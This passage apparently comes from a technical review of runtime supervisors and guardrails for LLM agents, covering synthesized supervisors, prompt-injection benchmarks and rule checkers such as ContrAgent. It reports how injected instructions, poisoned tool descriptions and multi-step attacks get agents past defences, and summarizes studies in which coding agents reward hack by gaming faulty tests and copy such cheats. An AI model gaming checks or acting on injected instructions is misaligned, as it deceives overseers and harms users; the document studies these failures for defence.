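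| Two-step rollout, with completion uncontrollable | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

The first three versions assume that the supervisor can stop a rollout from completing. In the first, an approved patch gets permanently stuck if an incident happens before the rollout, so the supervisor has to block all approvals. Adding a way to abort prevents a rollout that has already started from getting stuck, but doesn't help with an approval that the agent can no longer use. If freezes can end, the agent can wait for that and then deploy.

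That third version relies on a power the harness doesn't have, since an honest model treats the completion of a rollout as uncontrollable. The fourth version makes this one change, and the algorithm now deletes six of the 30 states:

| Deleted states | Reason |
|---|---|
| The two in which a release went live during a freeze | The specification forbids them |
| The two with a rollout under way | An incident and then completion can lead to a forbidden state, and the supervisor can refuse neither |
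| The two with an unspent approval | The supervisor can never allow the rollout to start, so the task cannot finish |

The supervised system can reach only 20 of the remaining 24 states, because the other four occur only after a deployment, and no safe supervisor permits a deployment in this version.

The fourth row understates the problem, because there the supervisor avoids the dead end by blocking the reviewer's approval, and a harness should not block a human decision. When Gu and Zhu made the review and the test verdict uncontrollable as well, the algorithm deleted states all the way back to the start. A pending review can now end in a useless approval at any time, so the algorithm deletes that state. It then deletes the state before it, where a patch has passed its tests but can no longer proceed, and so on. Only the six states with a completed task survive, so no safe and nonblocking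 supervisor exists.

### A missing control point

The solution is to split the rollout into two steps. The infrastructure first prepares the release without making it live (*staging*), and a separate *publish* action then makes it live. The completion of staging is still uncontrollable, but it is now harmless, because if a freeze begins before the release is published, the staged release waits until the freeze ends. The split adds two states, for a total of 32. The algorithm deletes only the two forbidden states, and the result is the same when the review and the test verdict are uncontrollable.

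Showing that no supervisor exists is probably the most useful thing synthesis does in this example. The sensible-looking rule "Start a rollout only with an approval and without a freeze", which the one-step model already contains, fails only if an incident occurs during a rollout, and a test could easily miss that case. The algorithm considers every order of events, so when no supervisor exists, it has proved that the fault lies in the deployment mechanism and that a better language model or a stricter prompt would not help. The order of the deletions also points to the cause, because the states with a rollout under way are the first to be deleted after the forbidden ones, but somebody still has to think of the remedy.

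The deployment slot lacks a control point of the same kind, because its harness cannot hold back a queued job.

After the split, the supervisor blocks only one action that the net enables, publishing during a freeze. An engineer could have written that rule quickly by hand, but would not have had the proof that it is sufficient with two steps and that no rule is sufficient with one.

The proof also assumes that publishing is instantaneous. If it takes ten minutes and nobody can interrupt it, the second step has the same flaw as the original rollout. In Santos-Grueiro's approach, the service that makes the change checks the authorization in the same indivisible operation. This is harder when one service records freezes and another publishes. The first can then issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, but the publishing service may still accept it after a freeze has begun. This can happen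 for at most the reservation's lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. A company that cannot tolerate even a few seconds' delay in enforcing a freeze needs a way to revoke reservations or make the two services act together.

### The prompt-injection simulation

Gu and Zhu also simulated attacks on the release agent. A script played the part of the language model and usually proposed the correct next step. With a set probability, which they varied from 0 to 0.5, an injected instruction made it propose starting the rollout immediately. It also proposed a legitimate step too early 15% of the time. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting with each of three architectures:

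- one that executes every proposal;
- one with a classifier that misses either 10% or 30% of injected proposals and never blocks a legitimate one;
- the execution harness.

The harness never allowed a rollout without approval, whatever the injection rate, and it completed every task. It refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per episode. With the classifier, unauthorized rollouts became more frequent as the injection rate rose. They occurred in about 15% of episodes even without injections, because the script sometimes tried to start the rollout when it should have requested the review, and the classifier checks only for attacks.

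These results are less impressive than they sound. The harness's perfect score follows from the net, since a rollout cannot start while the approval place is empty. The 15% for the classifier comes from the rate of early proposals that Gu and Zhu chose. The simulation had no incidents, and every test and review succeeded, so the injected proposal always failed the third check and the synthesized supervisor was never needed. Any other supervisor would have produced the same curve. Since the proposer was a script, the simulation cannot show how often a real model would act on the injection, or whether it would continue sensibly after a refusal.

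The tests of ToolFence fill part of this gap, because they used real language models. The table gives the results for Qwen3-max:

| Type of attack (benchmark) | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in tool results (AgentDojo) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| Hidden instructions and poisoned memory (ASB) | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
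| Poisoned tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| Attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

So marks that an action must match and use up can stop many attacks on real agents with little disruption to ordinary work. This supports only the third check, because ToolFence does not synthesize a supervisor. Instead, a language model derives the rules from the user's request, and a second model can grant more permissions during the task. Li and colleagues trace some of the successful long attacks to this second model. The attacker scatters instructions across several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step, and the second model approves it.

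Gu and Zhu's harness has no such weakness, because the language model cannot add transitions to the net. But this also means that an agent cannot take a legitimate step that nobody modelled. Tests of ToolFence suggest how much such a restriction can matter. When Li and colleagues switched off the extra permissions in tests with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence at all. A fixed net makes more sense for a routine such as releasing software than for an assistant that gets a different request every time.

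### Several agents in one net

The admission rule does not limit the harness to one agent. Since the harness handles proposals one at a time, all the agents can draw on the same marks. If two release agents share one change window, they compete for a single mark, which goes to the agent whose proposal the harness processes first. The structure of the net can also fix which agent does what and in which order. But Gu and Zhu's worked example has only one agent, so they have not shown what synthesis would find for a team.

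Handling calls one at a time does not guarantee that the agents' work fits together. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a failure on a live server cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service that ran a faulty version of some software. Agent B had to set up a *canary*, a trial copy of one service that later receives a small share of the real traffic. Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. Agent B then looked up the version that the original service was running, which was still the faulty one, and created the canary with it. About two seconds later, agent A repaired the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other began.

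Each call was legitimate when it took effect, so a harness that only checks individual calls would have admitted them all. A designer could rule out this failure by treating the lookup as an event. The lookup would produce a mark coloured with the version found, and creating the canary would require that mark to match a version known to be good. But the designer would have to foresee which lookups matter, and Lyu and colleagues point out that agents read widely and in ways that are hard to predict. Their system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and relies on the language model to judge whether the agent's plan is still valid. In their tests, a cheap model misjudged the relevance of a notice in 5% of trials. That may be acceptable for coordination among cooperative agents, but a harness designed for untrusted models cannot base a safety guarantee on the model's judgment.

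Another obstacle is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The release agent has 32 states because each of its 16 stages of work can occur with or without a freeze. Two such agents with their own reviewers and change windows would have up to 16² × 2 = 512 states, and five would have up to about two million. Gu and Zhu leave compositional synthesis to future work.

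They also leave partial observation for later work. Their supervisor always has access to the exact marking, which shows whether a freeze is in force. If incident reports could go missing, a freeze could begin unnoticed at any time, so a safe supervisor could never allow the agent to publish. Checking for a freeze just before publishing solves this case, but some hidden events leave nothing to check. In general, the supervisor would need to estimate the state, and Cui and colleagues note that synthesis under partial observation is PSPACE-hard.

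## Agents that try again or adapt after a refusal

When a classical supervisor disables a machine's *start* event, the machine stays idle and gets no information from the refusal. An AI agent gets an error message, which may affect what it proposes next. Such refusals are now routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several plans run in auto mode from August 14, 2026, so a classifier checks their tool calls.

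### What a refusal leaves intact

Suppose agent 1's job occupies the deployment slot, and agent 2 calls three times before the job ends and once afterwards. The harness refuses the first three calls and admits the fourth. A refused call is not an event in the model, so the model records only *call1, run1, done1, call2*, and the safety proof holds however often an agent tries. But complete mediation matters more when agents adapt, because a refused agent may look for another route to the same result.

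Completion is less certain, because an agent that repeats the same refused call forever never finishes, even under a nonblocking supervisor. Retrying also costs money, since every proposal takes an inference call. If agent 1's job takes ten minutes and agent 2 tries every ten seconds, agent 2 makes about 60 useless calls. The harness could avoid this by holding the call and answering it once the slot is free, which would leave the sequence of events in the model unchanged.

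### The price of another attempt

Gu and Zhu show that the maximally permissive supervisor can be a poor choice when retries carry a penalty. In their example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room that is safe but gives access to a forbidden action. At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability a and going directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes the forbidden action with probability b and the exit to the goal with probability 1 − b. After a refusal, it draws again from the same probabilities.

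The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, since it can still refuse the forbidden action there. Each call in the room succeeds with probability 1 − b, so the agent needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average to get out. Adding the first call gives an expected total of

1 + a/(1 − b)

A stricter supervisor refuses entry to the room. The agent then has to propose the direct route, which takes 1/(1 − a) calls on average. Both supervisors are safe and nonblocking, but their costs can differ greatly:

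| a (enters the room) | b (tries the forbidden action there) | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 calls | 100 calls |

The stricter supervisor has a lower cost exactly when b is greater than a. As b approaches 1, perhaps because an injected instruction keeps prompting the agent to take the forbidden action, the cost of the permissive supervisor grows without limit. Gu and Zhu note that it was already known from earlier work on optimal supervisory control that the lowest-cost supervisor may be stricter than the most permissive one. Their contribution is to derive the cost from an untrusted agent's retries while keeping safety an absolute requirement.

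If the number of calls is limited, an agent that needs extra calls may fail its task. With a limit of N calls, the agent fails with probability ab^(N−1) under the permissive supervisor and a^N under the stricter one. For ten calls and the values in the first row of the table, these probabilities are about 19% and 0.1% respectively. For the values in the second row, the agent almost never fails under the permissive supervisor but fails about 90% of the time under the stricter one.

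### The least intrusive supervisor

Gu and Zhu call a supervisor *least intrusive* if no safe and nonblocking supervisor has a lower expected cost. To find one, let J(q) be the smallest expected number of calls needed to finish from state q. Suppose the maximally permissive supervisor would allow an action that leads from q to q′. The least intrusive supervisor allows it if and only if

J(q′) ≤ J(q)

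Admitting or refusing the action uses one call, leaving J(q′) to go if it is admitted and J(q) if it is refused. In the example, the rule admits the agent to the room exactly when b ≤ a. If the designer counts only refusals, the condition becomes J(q′) ≤ J(q) + 1. Several supervisors may achieve the minimum count, but Gu and Zhu prove that one of them allows everything the others allow. A program can compute this supervisor in time polynomial in the number of reachable states.

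They also applied the rule to the order of their release agent's tests and security scan. Suppose that after the tests but before the scan, the agent requests an immediate rollout with probability h, and the harness refuses, so the agent has to try again. If h exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, the rule puts the scan first, which requires one extra monitor place. At h = 0.98, the premature requests cause about 24 extra refusals under the maximally permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the least intrusive one.

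This saving depends on the agent making the request after only one of the two checks. If the agent is equally likely to make it after either check, their order makes no difference and the rule has no effect. That may be more realistic when the request comes from an instruction hidden in an issue description, because the instruction stays in the agent's context whichever check comes first.

The calculation assumes that the agent's proposals depend only on the current state of the net, not on earlier refusals, and that the harness does not show the agent which actions the supervisor would permit. If either assumption is false, the supervisor is still safe, because the rule only removes options from a supervisor that is already safe, but the number of calls the agent needs may differ from the calculation. A bad estimate of the probabilities can also change that number. If the true values are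 a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the designer estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the rule picks the stricter supervisor, and the agent needs 100 calls where 2 would have been enough.

### What agents do with a refusal

Real agents respond to the information in a refusal. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on customer-service tasks behind a harness that checks each call against formal rules. In one condition, the models received only a notice that the call had not been executed. In the other, they also received the name of the violated rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

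| | Bare refusal | Refusal with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct refused actions | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a harness, the models completed 72.7% of the tasks. The difference in completion between refusals with and without reasons could be due to chance, but the drop in repeated attempts is clearer. The 2-billion-parameter model made about 1.9 attempts per refused action without a reason and 1.4 with one. Even with reasons, the agents seldom turned a refused action into a permitted one, partly because the rules prohibited some actions outright.

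After a refusal, the harness in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a call that complies with the rules. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while required steps remain, up to a limit on the number of calls. The share of airline tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest gain for these two models was Haiku's on retail tasks, from 23% to 26%. Methods that blocked calls without such guidance did worse, often because the agents kept repeating blocked calls.

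Explanations carry a risk that these tests do not measure. As Gu and Zhu point out, an injected instruction can make the agent try a protected action, infer something from the refusal and leak it through a later call that the harness permits. Telling the agent everything the supervisor allows would spare the attacker the probing. A harness can safely disclose some information, such as the actions the net enables before the supervisor chooses, without disrupting the cost model.

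Anand and colleagues also tried making the forbidden call impossible to write. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their token shield gives zero probability to tokens that could only lead to a forbidden tool name. This comes close to the classical meaning of disabling an event. In Gu and Zhu's room, a perfect shield would make the first call in the room succeed, so the permissive supervisor would require only 1 + a calls. The real shield restricts each argument separately, so the model can still combine them badly, and the harness must also check the finished call. The shield also requires access to the model's token probabilities. It helped Llama 3.1, which often failed to act on written advice.

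### Why ordinary logs can mislead

Logs of the agent working without a supervisor may not be enough to estimate a and b. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that such logs do not always show how the agent behaves once something starts blocking its calls.

The proof compares two systems, A and B, in which an agent makes two proposals. A monitor gives every proposal the same risk score, so the score doesn't help distinguish a violation from a harmless call. The first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, the second is always harmless in A but is a violation with probability p in B.

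Logs from ungated runs look the same for both systems because they contain no blocked calls. A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first proposal in both systems, and the second as well in system B. On average, it blocks 1 − q harmless proposals in system A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in system B. With q = p = 0.1, these are 0.9 and 1.8. The designer cannot work out which figure applies from ungated logs, however many logs there are.

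A synthesized supervisor's safety does not depend on such logs. But the probabilities in the threshold rule have to be estimated from runs that include refusals, and they may change again when the designer changes the supervisor.

Ray then ran a small Qwen model on office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. A second language model scored each proposed call, and the gate blocked those above a threshold. The table covers 949 runs per condition, and a separate rerun of 389 tasks that compared the outcome of each task with and without the gate:

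| | No gate | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks, of 949 | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Rerun: attack succeeded only without the gate | – | 29 | 34 |
| Rerun: attack succeeded only with the gate | – | 22 | 5 |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks, mainly by blocking most calls. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking sends the agent down a different path, but some of them may be noise. On the same 389 tasks, 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent in the first run and 38 in the rerun, although Ray had switched off random sampling. A second ungated rerun would have shown how many outcomes change even when the setup stays the same. The mathematical result does not depend on these experiments.

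If an agent tries a different path after a refusal, a synthesized supervisor would still refuse a forbidden action on that path, but it would not prevent a harm that its model leaves out. Sankar and colleagues' harness does not check the text of replies, and they found that attacks whose harm lay in that text succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

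### Cheating that spreads by example

A refusal can also influence agents that never received it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models, most of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that recognized particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. In the team experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

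Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents who got that sentence, 30 cheated. After that, examples in the record had a much larger effect:

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
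|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so only the large differences between them are informative. Rejecting a cheat clearly gave little protection. The AI reviewer was nearly perfect, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its verdicts still cheated. When an automatic label rejected the cheat, most agents still copied it.

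Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much when the code is identical. The record also shows them how to cheat, since the cheat is the only code in it that passes the faulty test. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record.

Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

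In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one persistent cheater and let each agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which models are resistant, because Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). In that study, training elicited cheating in some agents, and the cheating spread to others, including stronger models. The cheating could also bias the assignment of tasks towards the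 agents that cheated. Vaid's tasks all had the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such chains begin in ordinary use.

### What a supervisor can do about habits

Vaid's cheating agents needed only the actions the honest agents used: reading files, writing code and submitting it. A supervisor that observes only a *submit* event cannot tell the two groups apart. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would help the harness distinguish them, though a cheat that the tests miss would still get through.

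The designer can also limit what other agents see. Adding code to the shared record can be a separate controllable event, like the publish step in the release example, and the supervisor can allow it only after the hidden tests pass. A refused submission then goes back only to its author. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, but the low rate of cheating among agents without a cheating neighbour is encouraging. Removing rejected cheats would not prevent those that agents invent for themselves, as some did in the first round.

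Controlling which agents read which files is harder to fit into Gu and Zhu's model, because reading a document is not an event in it. A designer worried about contagion would have to make reading a controllable event, which would enlarge the plant and lead to more refusals.

The effect of a warning also depends on its timing. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat before anyone had labelled the cheat, cheating was held to 20%, but when the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated. A supervisor can make acceptance wait for a review. It cannot make an agent write the warning, although a supervisor with forced events could post a standard one. Such a supervisor could also bring in a fresh agent to replace one that has seen a cheat accepted, since most of the carry-over disappeared when only written notes passed between the two agents.

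These measures limit exposure but don't change the agents' tendencies, so the harness may receive many more forbidden proposals as a habit spreads. In the retry model, b then depends on what other agents have done, and an estimate from an agent working alone can be far too low. With a = 0.5, a rise in b from 0.07 to 0.94 would increase the expected number of calls under the maximally permissive supervisor from about 1.5 to 9.3. These values of b are the shares of Vaid's agents that cheated when working alone and after seeing an accepted cheat, not probabilities per call, so the result is only an illustration. Still, agents that share a record could all start to need more calls at the same time.

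## Runtime rules and shields compared with synthesized supervisors

Several recent systems check an agent's tool calls without synthesizing a supervisor. People or language models write the rules, and a program tests each proposed call against them. To see what synthesis adds, suppose agent 1's deployment is Queued and agent 2 makes a call. The rule forbids both agents from Running at once, and the harness can refuse calls but not job starts. Its decision on *call2* depends on the test it applies:

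| Test applied to *call2* | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call itself break the rule? | No, because no job is running yet | Admit |
| Would every continuation break the rule? | No, because agent 1's job may end before agent 2's starts | Admit |
| Is a collision too likely? | Depends on past runs and on the chosen threshold | Either |
| Could uncontrollable events alone cause a collision? | Yes, *run1* followed by *run2* | Refuse |

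A harness that refuses only the violating step acts too late, because that step is the second *run* event. Refusing a call only when every continuation breaks the rule also fails, because the call goes through if even one continuation obeys the rule. Before the agents start, the standard synthesis algorithm checks from every state whether uncontrollable events could break the rule.

An engineer who knows about the queue can write a better rule by hand, such as "no deployment call while an earlier job is outstanding". Most of the systems below could enforce this rule, but unlike synthesis, they would not prove that no looser rule is safe.

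### How ContrAgent checks a call

ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a classical supervisor in its machinery. It works as follows:

1. It records each of the agent's actions as one step. When a tool returns a result, the result goes into the record of the call that produced it.
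2. It applies a fixed set of true-or-false tests to each step, such as whether the agent called the refund tool or whether the amount is at most $42. No language model takes part.
3. A *contract* combines these tests into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. Both are formulas in a temporal logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One example guarantee forbids refunds before an approval and refunds above $42.
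4. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton that reads the test results step by step.
5. Before a call runs, ContrAgent advances the automata as if the call had happened. If this shows that every continuation would violate the guarantee, it blocks the call, restores the earlier state and tells the agent which contract was at stake. A $50 refund fails here even after an approval.

A contract that only forbids two Running jobs would therefore admit *call2*. The designer could add an assumption that the service never starts one job while another is running. If two releases then collided, ContrAgent would attribute the failure to the service rather than the agent, but the assumption would not have prevented the collision. ContrAgent separates tests that the agent's actions decide from tests that its environment, including other agents, decides. This resembles the split between controllable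 and uncontrollable events, but Xiao and colleagues use it to analyse contracts and assign failures, not to look ahead.

Contracts can also require actions. If a contract requires a confirmation at some point after each refund, an unfinished session can't violate it, because the agent may still send the confirmation. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. If the contract requires the confirmation to be the next action after the refund, ContrAgent rejects any other action.

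Xiao and colleagues check a library of contracts for conflicts by testing whether all the contracts can hold together. This test is weaker than the nonconflict condition for modular supervisors. In the earlier example with the deployment slot and the test database, the contracts for the two resources can hold together, for instance when only agent 1 works, so the test finds no conflict even though the agents can deadlock.

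### Four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent in live use on one benchmark and on recorded runs from three others:

| Benchmark and measure | Comparison | ContrAgent | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench: permitted tasks completed / forbidden tasks blocked | No guard 91% / 32%; rules in the prompt 64% / 94%; language-model judge 24% / 98% | 90% / 98% | 0.10 ms |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o: attacks that succeed / ordinary tasks completed | No guard 47.7% / 72.6%; attack classifier 8.0% / 41.9%; tool filter 6.8% / 71.8% | 11.1% / 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
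| R-Judge: F1 score for spotting unsafe records | GPT-4o 74.4%; humans about 89% | 91.8% | 0.04 ms per record |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1, retail: tasks that succeed in all four attempts | 52.6%, judged by outcome alone | 46.5% also break no rule | 0.59 ms |

(The F1 score combines false alarms and misses into one number.)

SOPBench is the strongest evidence because agents had to carry on after a refusal. It covers seven customer service areas, and the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with rules in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task, while the judge added 1.34 seconds.

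The AgentDojo figures are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues replayed old runs and counted an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, so the agent could not try another route. They also took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. The tool filter, which uses a language model to choose the permitted tools, stopped more attacks and completed at least as many tasks, though it took about 500 ms per call. A version of ContrAgent that learned from the attacks let only 0.79% succeed, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

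On τ²-bench, ContrAgent scored runs only after they had finished. Claude 3.7 solved 59.6% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but it broke at least one rule on each of those tasks. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, its combined score for solving tasks and following the rules was 59%, so a compliance figure can depend heavily on one formality.

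### AgentSpec, Agent-C, FORGE and ProbGuard

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm. Its checks cover the current state and the planned action. In the deployment example, a check for running jobs would block *call2* only if it also covered queued jobs. AgentSpec can also take an action of its own, much like a supervisor that forces events. One rule makes a self-driving car keep a longer distance when another vehicle is within ten metres.

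*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps the whole history of an agent's tool calls and their results. A logic solver checks whether some continuation of that history complies with the policy. If none does, Agent-C has the model write a different call. With open-weight models, it can do this during generation and discard only the faulty part.

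The solver considers every logically possible continuation, including ones the tools might fail to deliver. Suppose the policy requires an agent to close each file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could logically close it later, even if the file service may crash in between. A nonblocking supervisor would stop the agent from opening the file if the plant model included a crash from which the agent could never recover. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' state. Two agents that share a deployment slot break this assumption, because agent 1 can take the slot after Agent-C checks agent 2's call but before the call runs.

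FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), is built for several agents. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph whose edges show what may have influenced what. It uses policies written in Datalog, a database language whose rules can follow a chain of edges of any length. A policy can therefore block an email whose content depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document, even if the information passed through other agents.

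A test of FORGE used a drug-safety system in which several agents must get a supervisor agent's approval before querying a government database. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, because blocked agents obtained approval and tried again. All 30 runs reached the right answer, and the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

The slot requires a different kind of rule because, if the agents have not communicated, the causal history of agent 2's call does not include agent 1's job. The policy would need separate information about the state of the deployment service. Even then, FORGE waits only until it has recorded everything in the call's own history, so two independent calls that arrive together might both pass. Gu and Zhu's harness avoids this by processing proposals one at a time.

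*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts violations. It reduces past runs to a small set of states, such as "stove on, agent outside the kitchen", and estimates the probability of each transition from how often it occurred. Plausible transitions that never occurred get a small probability. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the chance of staying safe from the current state and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

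Suppose that, in the logs, agent 2 calls during one in ten of agent 1's releases, and half of these overlaps end in a collision. The chance of completing the release safely is then 95% while only agent 1 is Queued, and 50% once both are. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene only after *call2* had gone through, too late for the harness to refuse it. With a threshold of 96%, it would intervene in every release by agent 1. ProbGuard would avoid this problem if it scored the state that a proposed call would lead to, but its decision would still depend on the logs.

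| System | What it tracks | How it treats uncontrollable events | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Current state and planned action | They can trigger a rule, but it does not predict them | Stopped over 90% of unsafe code and every hazardous household task; safe household tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Agent-C | One agent's calls, results and tool state | No model of them | No violations; retail tasks completed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% |
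| FORGE | Influences among events, across agents | Records them afterwards | Unauthorized queries fell from 40 to 0; a median check took under 1 ms with 32 agents at once |
| ProbGuard | Simplified states and learned transition probabilities | Mixes them with the agent's own choices | Unsafe household behaviour fell by 65%, with 80% of the usual task completion; driving warnings came up to 15.8 s early without false alarms |

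Agent-C and FORGE were tested on compliance with the same rules they enforced, which makes their perfect scores less surprising. The tests show that the enforcement works and that agents can usually finish their tasks under it, but they don't show whether the rules were the right ones.

### Shields for learning agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced the timing problem earlier. A learning agent tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards, so without protection it will sometimes try dangerous ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) placed a *shield* between the learner and its environment. They computed the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, treating the learner and the environment as players in a game. The shield keeps the system in states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever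 the environment does. It either limits the learner to safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

This calculation is nearly the same as the one the standard algorithm uses to delete unsafe states. A shield for the deployment slot would treat the *run* and *done* events as the environment's moves and prevent *call2* while agent 1 is Queued. The basic shield doesn't require that the agent can still finish its task, so in the earlier example of a release that can get permanently stuck, it would let the release start if waiting forever counts as safe.

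*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends shielding to several learners. One version uses a central shield that checks the agents' joint action. That shield grows quickly with the number of agents, so another version uses several smaller shields, each responsible for part of the state space.

Later work gives each agent its own shield. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into individual ones that need no communication. In several tasks, the agents did about as well as under the central shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes each agent's shield separately, assuming that the other agents keep their own guarantees. This reduced computing time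 in the case studies from hours to seconds. Separate shields can't supply missing information, though. If each shield observed only its own agent's deployment events, somebody would still have to assign the slot permanently to one agent.

### The link with reactive synthesis

Shields come from reactive synthesis, which computes a program that satisfies a temporal-logic formula whatever its environment does. Reactive synthesis usually produces one strategy for choosing the program's outputs, whereas the goal in supervisory control is the most permissive set of allowed events. In the 2017 journal version of their comparison, Ehlers and colleagues proved that the basic nonblocking problem, for a single supervisor that observes every event, can be translated into a reactive synthesis problem with a separate plant model and an added requirement of maximal permissiveness.

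They needed the formula AG EF *marked*, which means that from every state the closed loop can reach, some continuation leads to a marked state. The linear temporal logic in ContrAgent describes one sequence at a time, so it can require a task to finish but cannot express that finishing remains possible. Basic supervisory control, however, cannot require that an agent eventually gets a turn.

Translating between the fields has practical uses. Gagliardi and colleagues passed discrete-event problems to two reactive synthesis programs, Strix and Spectra, and their staged method sometimes made the programs more effective. Engineers could likewise use ContrAgent's contracts as specifications for a supervisor. The guarantee "never two Running jobs" compiles to a small automaton. Given that automaton and the plant's nine joint states, the standard algorithm would refuse *call2*. Contracts with counters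 would take more work, because ContrAgent keeps the counts outside the automaton and synthesis would have to add them to the model.

### Replacing an unsafe action

A refusal is safe for the deployment slot because an idle agent harms nobody. But a car moving towards an obstacle will hit it if the guardrail only refuses the next steering command. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a guardrail that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. The guardrail is a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, that reads a text description of the situation. The paper appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026.

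The method starts from a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure. For a shopping agent, the margin might be the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a starting situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(sₜ))

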